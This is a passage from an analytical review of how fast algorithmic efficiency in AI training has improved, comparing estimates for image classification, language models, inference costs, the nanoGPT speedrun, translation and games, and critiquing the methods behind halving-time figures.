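Tadepalli argues that an average is safer than any single estimate because every available estimate has flaws and the flaws differ. Tadepalli does not claim that image classifiers resemble chatbots. It helps that the running-cost estimate and the main language-training estimate are close, although they come from different kinds of data.

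The vision rate has very little effect on this average. Removing it and redistributing its weight proportionally leaves the result at 0.92, and replacing its nine-month halving time with the older 16 months lowers the result to 0.85. That small change matters for the headline result because research effort grows at 0.86 in the model. Efficiency grows 1.07 times as fast as research effort with the nine-month rate, just enough for acceleration, but 0.99 times as fast with the 16-month rate, which is just short of it. Tadepalli considers a gap of that size meaningless given the quality of the data, which seems right.

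The 0.09 is a bigger problem. Tadepalli notes that the estimates differ by an order of magnitude, and finds that this one rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs. But the spread around the average reflects only the error each source reports, not the differences between sources. The 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02, which excludes the 0.09, one of the four estimates averaged. Pooling this way makes sense if the sources are noisy measurements of the same quantity. The 0.09 and the 0.99 measure different quantities, since the 0.09 leaves out gains that grow with scale and the 0.99 includes them. Removing the 0.09 would raise the average to about 1.08 and the ratio to about 1.26.

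The claim that the vision rate roughly carries over would fail if a well-funded and fast-moving field had a clearly different rate. Hernandez and Brown report something close to such a case. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of machine translation performance fell 61-fold in three years, a halving every six months. At the vision rate it would have fallen about fivefold. They take this as a sign that the vision trend understates progress on the most prominent capabilities. They also accept that part of algorithmic progress is specific to a domain, which could make vision unrepresentative in either direction, but they think this matters less than the gains their method leaves out. Calling the two rates "similar" therefore means allowing halving times that differ by nearly a factor of three. A similarity that loose isn't much use for forecasting, because over ten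 years a 16-month halving time gives a 181-fold gain and a six-month one gives about a millionfold gain.

### The case that it does not

Grace warned seven years before the 44-fold figure appeared that the choice of benchmarks could bias estimates of algorithmic progress. People studying the subject may think first of problems where progress was unusually fast or unusually slow, and people who write about progress often want to show that there has been a lot of it. Once a field has a benchmark, researchers aim at it, so easily measured qualities may improve faster than the vaguer ones people want. Her example is speech recognition, where accuracy in fixed conditions is much easier to measure than the range of conditions in which a system works well. She concludes that in many cases readers should treat such estimates as "optimistic rather than representative".

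Her data show the effect. One of her six areas is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In regular competitions, solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year, but surveys that chose their problems afterwards found significantly faster progress. Solvers for mixed-integer programming, a type of planning problem, roughly doubled in speed every year, but she notes that the area drew attention because it had improved so much. She therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective studies, and problems that people singled out early more than those they chose once progress was visible.

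ImageNet does fairly well on the first of these tests, because the contest organisers fixed the images and the scoring before anyone knew the results. It does badly on the second, because Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's accuracy as their target in 2020, long after its importance was clear. They also looked for benchmarks on which people agreed there had been large progress, which is selection by outcome. This makes their prediction partly circular, though not entirely, because a field can improve its capabilities by using more computation without any gain in efficiency. They acknowledge this problem and say that an ideal measure might follow the problems people consider most important, whether or not anyone is making progress on them.

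Grace does not think that selection makes the estimates useless. A trend that holds across a wide range of problems probably holds outside that range too, and an optimistic sample is still a good guide to how fast progress can be. The vision rate would then be roughly an upper limit. That limit may hold for less popular fields, but it does not hold for translation and language, where the measured rates are faster than the 16-month vision rate.

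A different argument comes from Ajeya Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, her 2020 attempt to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She needed to know how fast the computation for such a system would fall, and the ImageNet paper was her main source. Her reasons for expecting a slower rate go roughly as follows:

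1. ImageNet and similar benchmarks set narrow, well-defined problems that large groups of researchers can work on directly.
2. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody can work directly on making one cheaper to train.
3. The computation it needs can therefore fall only "via proxies", for example when an improvement to image classifiers or language models also happens to help.
4. Gains that arrive indirectly will probably be smaller than gains on the benchmark itself.

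Cotra adds that a transformative model may need several partly independent skills, such as vision, language and motor control, in which case progress in one of them won't be enough. If each skill took a third of the training computation and only vision improved, the total would fall by at most a third, which is less than one halving. To allow for all this, she lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, but said there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would want to adjust the other way. She accounted for the chance of a breakthrough separately.

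The first premise is weaker than it looks. Researchers worked hard on ImageNet, but they designed the later networks for final accuracy or low computation when running, not for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with little training computation. The 44-fold gain was therefore itself a by-product of work on other goals. Those goals were closely related to training efficiency, since they involved the same pictures and labels, and Cotra's argument lacks an estimate of how quickly gains shrink as the goals become less related.

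Her forecast has held up poorly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the report, examines how it got algorithmic progress "so wrong" and reprints her admission that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Researchers have since measured faster rates for language, but these do not refute the proxy argument, because predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article is also a narrow benchmark that researchers can work on directly. The falling cost of reaching a fixed GPQA Diamond score is better evidence, since companies build general-purpose models for many uses besides that test. That cost fell about 3.2-fold a year after accounting for hardware, which counts against the idea that progress is much slower when researchers must work through proxies. This is only moderate evidence, because it concerns running costs, comes from few models, and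 involves a well-known test that developers do pay attention to.

The remaining reason to doubt that the vision rate carries over is that some of the techniques may suit little besides images. For example, ShuffleNet's designers credited much of its efficiency to a sparser form of convolution, which slides a small filter across a picture. The language models that now dominate the field make little use of convolutions. Hernandez and Brown allow that even the more general techniques might produce only small gains on some tasks, such as reasoning. However, Ho and colleagues note that the transformer, a network design developed for translation, has become common in vision. Good ideas can therefore move between language and vision, but one shared design does not mean that efficiency improves at the same rate in both.

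Anyone who thinks the vision rate is too fast for other areas should change their mind if equally fast rates appear on tasks chosen before anyone knew how fast progress would be. Competitions that set new problems every year come closest to this. Finding more popular benchmarks with fast trends does not answer the objection.

### The case that there is no single rate

Gundlach and colleagues reject the idea that a field has a single rate of efficiency improvement. The other researchers discussed so far assume it does, and disagree about whether other fields share the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues base their argument on scale-dependent gains, which improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones.

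Suppose that a new method's compute-equivalent gain over an old one grows with training computation C according to

gain(C) = k × C^δ

where k and δ are constants. Suppose also that researchers invent nothing further, but that the computation in the largest training runs grows by a factor g every year. Someone who compares each year's model with the old method will then see the gain rise by a factor of g^δ a year. Gundlach and colleagues take g to be 4.1. With δ at about 0.35, the measured gain rises by about 64% a year, which looks like steady algorithmic progress although nobody has had a new idea. They suggest that much of the historical trend in language may have this origin, with growth in computation doing what earlier studies put down to the passage of time.

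Measured growth in efficiency depends on the choice of reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger language models that all use the same modern design, a transformer in which only part of the network processes each token. Relative to the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, the efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth is zero. So even if efficiency is certain to keep rising relative to a fixed old method, it may not improve on the models people use now.

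Whether algorithms have improved faster for language than for vision depends on the size of the training run. The record-setting classifiers in the ImageNet study used between 6 × 10^15 and 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. For language models at about 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed halves about every 30 months, compared with every 16 months for vision. At the scale of the large models of 2023, they estimate a 3,360-fold gain over the same years, or a halving about every 11 months. A university group and a frontier laboratory could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions.

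Ho and colleagues had already warned that some techniques stop helping as models grow and that others help only large models. They also tried versions of their formula in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time. These fitted the data nearly as well as the constant-rate version, so their dataset can't do much to rule out scale-dependent progress. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* explains that the statistical method in effect averages over performance levels, using a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true. If gains vary with scale, the average depends on which model sizes are in the data. Even Hernandez and Brown, who produced the field's best-known single number, say it is better to study the whole curve of performance against computation when a single multiplier comes out absurdly large.

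The evidence for this position comes from small language models, and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate from them across several orders of magnitude. The position also depends heavily on two changes: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a later correction to how much data a model of a given size should be trained on. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these account for 88% of the gains they can explain, measured in logarithms. Most of the other improvements they tested helped about equally at every scale. They acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs as carefully at large scale as transformers, and that better settings might narrow the gap. If it narrowed a lot, most of the case for scale dependence would disappear. Their experiments also provide no direct evidence about images. Hernandez and Brown found that GoogLeNet beat AlexNet at every amount of training computation, but that result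 is consistent with either a constant lead or a growing one.

A forecaster could also accept the whole argument and still use a yearly rate, because a scale-dependent gain behaves much like a trend over time as long as training budgets grow about as fast as they did in the past. The same rate would be wrong for a small developer, or for a future in which budgets stop growing.

### What would settle it

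Agreement between the measured rates is informative only if it is fairly close. The two ImageNet estimates differ by a factor of 1.8 on the same benchmark, so a language estimate between them, or slightly outside, is consistent both with equal rates and with rates that differ by half. More estimates from the same statistical method won't help much if the method is biased. It would be much more useful to have estimates from retraining old and new models on tasks not chosen for their progress.

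It also matters whether the improvements have the same causes. If vision and language improved at the same speed for unrelated reasons, the match would be a coincidence and no reason to expect a third field to improve at the same rate. Researchers can test this by adding the techniques that helped image classifiers to a language model, one at a time, and measuring the savings. Hernandez and Brown ran only a few such experiments even within vision. For the rest they relied on indirect evidence, including what each network's designers credited, and they note that designers have an incentive to emphasise whatever was new.

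The missing experiment on scale is to train image classifiers from 2012 and later years at many sizes and see whether the gap between them widens as computation grows. If the gap stays constant, a single rate for vision makes sense, and the problem with scale is confined to language. If it widens, the 44-fold figure applies only to training runs of about AlexNet's size, and the gain for larger networks would be greater.

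The last point of disagreement is the growth of research effort, which halving times don't show separately. Hernandez and Brown expect similar rates only where investment is comparable, so in effect they expect the return on research to carry over. They note that investment in AI companies rose about fivefold between 2012 and 2018, and think this probably helped sustain the rate of algorithmic progress they observed. Tadepalli collects estimates of the return, defined as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The central figures are about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.2 to 1.3 for vision and 1.9 for language models. If these are right, the same growth in research produces about 50% more doublings in language than in vision. But one vision estimate has an interval from 0.7 to 2.1 and the language estimate has one from 1.1 to 3.2, so the returns could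 easily be equal. Even if they are, a forecaster who applies the vision rate to robotics, for example, is also assuming that research on robotics will grow as fast as research on image classification did after AlexNet.

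## How fast language-model training has become more efficient

Forecasters mostly apply the image-classification rate to language models, so that is where it matters most whether the rate holds. The main evidence is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar halving time of nine months for image models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies use a method that critics have since questioned. Newer estimates of the efficiency gain for language models range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

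### Fitting a formula to 231 language models

Ho and colleagues scored models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Researchers had used all three for years, so Ho and colleagues could compare models from 2012 with models from 2023.

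The team collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. The formula needs each model's perplexity score, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, which were all available for around 231 models. For the main analysis, they kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

The formula starts from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after one of their models. It treats the loss as the sum of an error from having too few parameters (N) and an error from having too little training text (D). Ho and colleagues let both errors shrink with the calendar:

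L = A × N^(−α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B × D^(−β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here a and b set how fast each error falls when only the date changes, and Y and Y₀ are again the publication and reference years. The original law also has a floor, which the team usually left out because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. They report that including it did not change the halving times in practice.

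As in the simpler one-input formula, the halving times are (α/a) × ln 2 for parameters and (β/b) × ln 2 for text. The two rates of improvement add:

1/T(computation) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(text)

The fitted values are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. They give a halving time of about 12 years for parameters and 9.2 months for text, which combine to about 8.7 months for computation. By these estimates, nearly all the progress came from getting more out of each token rather than each parameter.

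That split is unreliable. The 95% intervals for a and b both include zero, so the fit is not enough to establish that either kind of efficiency improved. But when a random resample of the models gives a high value for one, it gives a low value for the other, and their sum is positive in about 95% of resamples. Epoch AI also reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from text to parameters, while the total changed much less. Forecasters use the total, so the unreliable split matters less for forecasting.

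### Eight months, with a wide margin

The March 2024 version of the paper gives a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues chose the formula behind this estimate from about 90 variants by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted each variant to all the language models but one, predicted the missing model, and repeated this for every model. Pooling the ten variants that predicted best gives a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

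In the version that appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues changed their estimates to 6.1 months for the preferred formula (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) and 7.5 months for the pooled variants (interval 1.7 to 22.5). The legend of one figure swaps the two medians. Both abstracts give "approximately every 8 months", but the accompanying interval widened from 5–14 months to 2–22 months. Epoch AI attributes the wider interval to updated data, and mentions that Whitfill also found a bug in the code, which changed the numbers little. Many people still quote the narrower interval. The wider one corresponds to yearly gains of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

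The best-known extrapolation from this work is that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, which corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months. A halving time of 8.4 months would give a gain of about 7,400-fold over the same nine years, and the two ends of the March interval would give gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

No pair of models in the data differs by 22,000-fold, or even by 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues note that such a pair is unlikely to exist, because someone would have had to train an early model with an enormous amount of computation for the time. They still count its absence as a reason for caution. They also say their work gives no compelling evidence that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a much larger old one.

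As a check, the team also tried a fixed-threshold measurement, using particular older models as the thresholds. In the March version, the halving time was 14.9 months for matching Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues report halving times of 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for a model called ALiBi. They distrust these results because they depend so much on which model is the threshold and because few later models qualify.

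The conference pair is still the closest language equivalent of the 44-fold vision result, and its halving times of 12 and 17 months fall on either side of Hernandez and Brown's 15 to 16. In both fields, the fitted formula gives eight or nine months and the fixed threshold gives closer to 15. This suggests, though only tentatively, that the method affects the answer more than the field does, since the 5.9 and 6.9 months in the earlier version do not fit the pattern.

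Other checks show how much the formula leaves open:

- **Changes in pace.** The formula assumes a constant rate, so the team let the rate change once, at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn. Progress came out faster after every cutoff, but only the 2017 cutoff made a pronounced difference. They say that the test is too weak to rule out smaller changes.
- **Models without the transformer design.** These alone give a halving time of 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8. A negative halving time means that efficiency was getting worse, so this subset settles nothing.
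- **Longer context.** Models have come to take in more preceding text when they predict a token, which lowers perplexity. By a rough calculation, this could account for a fall in loss 10% to 60% as large as the fall the team credits to algorithms.

Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. They think this is too large to be an artefact of changing evaluation habits, but it is still a small change from which to infer that the computation needed falls by half or more.

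### How independent is the match with vision?

The vision and language studies share two authors, use results from published papers, and keep at most three models per paper. Both also assume that efficiency grows by the same percentage every year, so neither fit can show that the rate was constant.

Erdil and Besiroglu's vision formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, whereas Ho and colleagues' language formula adds two power laws. To estimate training computation, Erdil and Besiroglu often had to guess how busy a laboratory's chips had been, while Ho and colleagues used parameter counts and amounts of text. Errors in those guesses could have distorted the vision result, but they can't have distorted the language result in the same way.

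A bias common to both studies would not necessarily invalidate the comparison. If the method made every halving time half as long as it should be, vision and language would still match, and only the estimated rate of progress would be wrong. The comparison would be worthless if the method tended to give similar answers whatever the true rates were. Whitfill's 2025 objection shows how that could happen.

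As with the vision fit, the estimate comes out too low if the laboratories with the best methods also train the biggest models, and too high if they train smaller ones. Whitfill derives the size of the error for a simplified case in which training text is the only input. Rearranged, the result is

measured rate + g = (true rate + g) × v / (v + c)

Here g is the yearly growth in training text, v measures how much models' training sets vary in size around the trend for their year, and c is the covariance between training-set size and quality of method, which is positive if better methods go with bigger training sets. The fit's estimate of total growth (more text plus better use of it) is off by a factor of v/(v + c). Because the growth in text is known, the whole error ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

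The same algebra applies to computation. Suppose computation doubles every six months in two fields, and the fit overstates the total growth rate by a quarter in both. True halving times of 28 and 14 months would then come out as about 12 and 8, and the twofold difference between the fields would shrink to a gap too small to detect within either study's interval. Nobody has shown that this happened, but training budgets did grow fast in both vision and language, so a match between the two fits is weaker evidence for transfer than a match between independent measurements would be.

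Whitfill also makes a first guess at the size of the error. Experiments that train one design at many sizes, and so hold algorithms fixed, give an exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. The measured rate of progress is b divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If 0.37 is right, the time for compute requirements to halve would rise from eight months to more than six years, and algorithms would have contributed very little.

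The ninefold figure is probably much too high. The exponent of 0.37 comes from a law with a floor and describes only one part of the loss above it. Ho and colleagues' formula has no floor, so its exponents have to describe all of the loss. Suppose the total loss is 2.4 and the part due to limited text is 0.3. Doubling the text with an exponent of 0.37 lowers the total by 2.8%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.04 in a formula without a floor. Kaplan and colleagues' law also has no floor, and its exponent of about 0.05 is close to what Ho and colleagues found. But Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they included a floor, so the missing floor may not fully explain the low exponents. They suspect that the range of model sizes in their data is responsible.

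Whitfill says that the two sets of results could differ for many reasons besides selection. In an Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho, one of the language study's lead authors, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The direction of the bias remains unknown and can't be determined from the data, because bigger models and better methods arrived together. Epoch AI's 2024 summary of the study had already listed that as a limitation.

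### Estimates from benchmark scores

One way around the selection problem is to measure the effect of extra computation separately. Some developers release a family of models that differ in size but are otherwise built the same way. Comparing models within a family shows how much performance rises with computation alone, and any remaining improvement from one year to the next comes from better methods and data.

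*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, uses this approach. It covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and places every model on a single capability scale, even where two models have taken none of the same tests. On this scale GPT-5 scores about 0.55 points above GPT-4.5. The formula for progress is

capability = k × ln(computation) + b

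where k is the benefit of computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers took k from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models in each. The average was 0.168, so doubling the computation adds about 0.12 points. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by about 0.3 points a year. That equals about 2.5 doublings of computation, or a sixfold yearly gain.

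The estimated gain depends heavily on k. It is fourfold using the LLaMA 2 family, twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1, and ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold across all families. When k is small, computation explains little of the rise in capability, so the researchers attribute the rest to algorithms. They are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that the gain is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

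The sixfold figure is based on the most capable models, some of which led because they used huge amounts of computation. The models with the best b at each date, meaning those that used computation most efficiently, show a ninefold yearly gain, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the same logic to a different measure of capability. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The calculation divides the growth in time horizon by the effect of computation on it, then subtracts the growth in computation. This gives an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' rate. However, time horizons reflect post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, and the Ho study left that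 out. The estimate of computation's effect comes from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and, again, Llama-3.1.

### The cost of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of using a model after training. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025, and estimates the yearly trend in this cost at a fixed benchmark score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

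Part of that fall has nothing to do with algorithms, because companies cut their margins when competitors appear and chips get cheaper. To remove the effect of margins, the team looked only at open-weight models, which should sell at close to the cost of running them because any company can host them. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, they divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left an average gain of about 3-fold a year. The rates varied widely, and before these adjustments the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

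*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure, a halving every seven and a half months, with Ho and colleagues' eight months and a guess of about 4-fold a year, or a halving every six months, by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The running-cost figure measures something different from the other two, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues assume that the computation needed to run a model grows roughly with the square root of the computation needed to train it. If the whole saving came from smaller models, each trained on proportionally less text, a 3-fold fall in running computation would go with a 9-fold fall in training computation. If it came from more efficient ways of running the same model, training computation would not fall at all. A 3-fold fall in running cost is therefore compatible with a wide range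 of rates of improvement in training efficiency.

### Catching up at 16-fold to 60-fold a year

The fastest estimates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training computation and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, in steps of five points, Scher found the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The median slope is a 16-fold yearly gain in efficiency, which halves the computation needed every 2.9 months. An average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusted more is about 57-fold, which halves it every two months.

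The individual lines vary widely, from a 2-fold fall per year for a score of 50 to a 30,000-fold fall per year for a score of 45. Each line is based on only two to eight models, so one inefficient or badly estimated model can change it greatly. Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of computation, was the first model in the data to reach 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably used far less, followed about a week later, too soon for a tenfold improvement in algorithms to explain the difference.

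Commenters on the post suggested that two very large models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were driving the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median, which is the better guide to these data, stayed at 16-fold.

The measured fall may also be too steep, for three reasons. First, many of the later models are reasoning models, which work through long chains of text before answering. They score higher for the same training computation partly because they use more computation each time they run. Second, the training figures mostly cover pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, and leave out the post-training that produces the reasoning. Third, newer models may have had more practice on the kinds of question in the index.

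Distillation is harder to classify, because a distilled model benefits partly from computation used to train another model, which isn't counted in its own total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore excludes distilled models from its main estimate. Scher includes them, arguing that existing models will normally help to train later ones, so a measure of how fast others can catch up should include that help. This is reasonable for measuring catch-up, but not for measuring progress at the frontier.

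Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. One critic, asked to forecast the same quantity for the year to September 2026, predicted about a 13-fold fall. They disagreed much more about whether all of it should be called algorithmic progress than about the number.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

None of these studies retrained old and new methods side by side on the same data, as Hernandez and Brown did for images. The closest equivalent for language models is a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun. Competitors use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on held-out text. The fastest run holds the record. The target is the loss reached by Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems,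 values such contests because the task resembles real AI research and the progress accumulates in public.

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), Karpathy's version took the equivalent of 45 minutes to train, and by January 2025 the record was three minutes. It stayed near three minutes until July, then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds by the autumn. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, which summarises METR's work, counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). In May 2026, djdumpling (2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds in *modded nanoGPT WR*, 0.6 seconds faster than the previous record, after dozens of failed experiments.

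The halving time depends heavily on the starting point:

| Period | Training time | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to May 2026 | 45 min to 81 s | 33× | 4.7 months |
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min to 3 min | 15× | 2 months |
| January 2025 to May 2026 | 3 min to 81 s | 2.2× | 14 months |

The early gains probably reflect the age of the baseline more than the pace of research. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so competitors could quickly add techniques published since then, such as better ways of encoding each token's position. Spreading the 33-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2 gives a halving time of about 17 months, but this is a rough figure because Karpathy's reproduction already used modern code. After the first eight months, contestants had to find new improvements, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the later ones had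 not been published elsewhere.

Like the ImageNet measurement, the speedrun fixes the target and the data, so better training text can't produce a record. But it counts time instead of FLOP, so faster code or less precise arithmetic can also set records. Gundlach adds in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the speedrun can't show gains that appear only in larger models, and that it suffers from benchmark hacking, meaning tricks that help with this target and little else. Missing those gains makes the speedrun understate progress at the scale of commercial models, while benchmark hacking makes it overstate progress in general.

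Karpathy has also measured the cost of matching the largest GPT-2, in a separate project called nanochat. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Karpathy's figures. The original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000, and by January 2026 a three-hour run costing about $73 got a better average score on 22 tests. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, but part of it comes from cheaper hardware. Removing the 11-fold gain that Moore's law would give over seven years leaves about 50-fold, a halving time of about 15 months. This is close to the vision rate, though the adjustment is crude and nanochat, unlike the speedrun, could use better training data.

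### Faster progress or different definitions?

The table shows each estimate with the quantity it measures. The halving times are simple conversions of the yearly gains.

| Source | What falls or improves | Yearly gain (range) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fitted formula, 2012–2023 | Pre-training computation for a fixed loss | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, fixed thresholds, 2019–2023 | Pre-training computation to match an older model | 1.7–2.0× | 12–17 months |
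| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Training computation for a fixed capability score | 6× (1–50×) | 4.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | The same | 9× (3–40×) | 3.8 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Training computation for a fixed time horizon | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Cost of running a model at a fixed score, without hardware gains | 3× | 7.6 months |
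| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, 2023–2025 | Least training computation that matches a score | 16–60× | 2–2.9 months |
| nanoGPT speedrun, since January 2025 | Training time on fixed chips for a fixed loss | 1.8× | 14 months |

The newer studies mostly give faster rates, which could mean that progress sped up after 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides some evidence of this, since its capability scores rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But capability can rise because of larger training runs as well as better methods, and the test that detected this acceleration also detected one in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

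Differences in definitions and methods alone can produce most of the spread in these estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports estimates from the same data that range from 4-fold to 20-fold depending on the choice of LLaMA family, and from 6-fold to 9-fold depending on which models are followed. Epoch AI lists two further methods from the same paper, which give 20-fold and 10-fold. The slowest rates in the table come from measures that follow pre-training or training time to a fixed loss, and the fastest comes from the measure that counts distillation, reasoning and better data as gains.

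Ho and colleagues left post-training out of their measure, which made little difference for most of their period because few language models had much of it. Epoch AI reports that individual post-training techniques are usually worth a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training computation, and that early reasoning models gained about 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests. A measure that included post-training throughout would therefore probably show a real speed-up in efficiency gains in recent years, but its size is unknown because developers publish very little about how much computation they spend on post-training.

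Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency across all training computation, including post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The essay supports "several times per year" by comparing two models directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scored well above GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both used about the same amount of training computation. Converting the difference in scores into computation gives a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. That range includes the vision estimate of a doubling every nine months (2.5-fold a year) but not the estimate of a doubling every 16 months (1.7-fold a year).

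For an old target and a fixed set of training data, as in the 44-fold vision result, the computation needed to train a language model probably halves about every 12 to 17 months, much as in vision. The computation needed to reach a given useful capability probably falls faster, because better data and post-training also reduce it. The ImageNet studies did not measure this second rate, so if a vision rate comes close to it, the match is partly luck.

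The highest rates are also harder to accept over longer periods. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10-fold a year its methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI finds this implausible because the two models' designs are so similar, which is partly why it credits much of the measured gain to better data and scale-dependent techniques.

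## Translation, games, reinforcement learning and classical algorithms

Outside image classification and language models, measured halving times run from 25 days to more than six years. The shortest come from neural networks that a single team improved within months, and the longest from classical computing, where researchers have worked on the same mathematical problems for decades and about half of the textbook problems have seen little or no gain. Some of the halving times depend as much on how progress is scored as on the field.

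### Translation and two games

Hernandez and Brown got their 61-fold gain in translation by comparing two systems that translate English into French. Seq2Seq, from 2014, used LSTMs, and training it took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. The Transformer, from 2017, introduced the design that most language models now use. The smaller of its two versions took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train in full and, according to its designers, matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. The gain is

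4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

or a halving every six months. The same calculation for GNMT, a 2016 Google system, and the larger Transformer gives 1.4 × 10^20 / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10^19) = 9 in one year, a halving about every four months.

The Seq2Seq figure comes from OpenAI's earlier analysis of training computation, which aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. A threefold error in either direction would put the gain between 20-fold and 180-fold and the halving time between five and eight months, still much shorter than the 16 months for vision. A bigger weakness is that both calculations end with the Transformer, and a single invention isn't enough to establish a trend. If nobody had improved on the Transformer for the next three years, the 61-fold gain would have been spread over six years, a halving every 12 months.

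Hernandez and Brown had even less data for games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used an estimated 4.4 times less computation in total and matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The computation needed to reach AlphaGo Zero's level therefore fell by a factor of about 8 (4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000) in roughly a year. OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2. Two months after it beat a professional team, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch to the same skill with a fifth of the computation.

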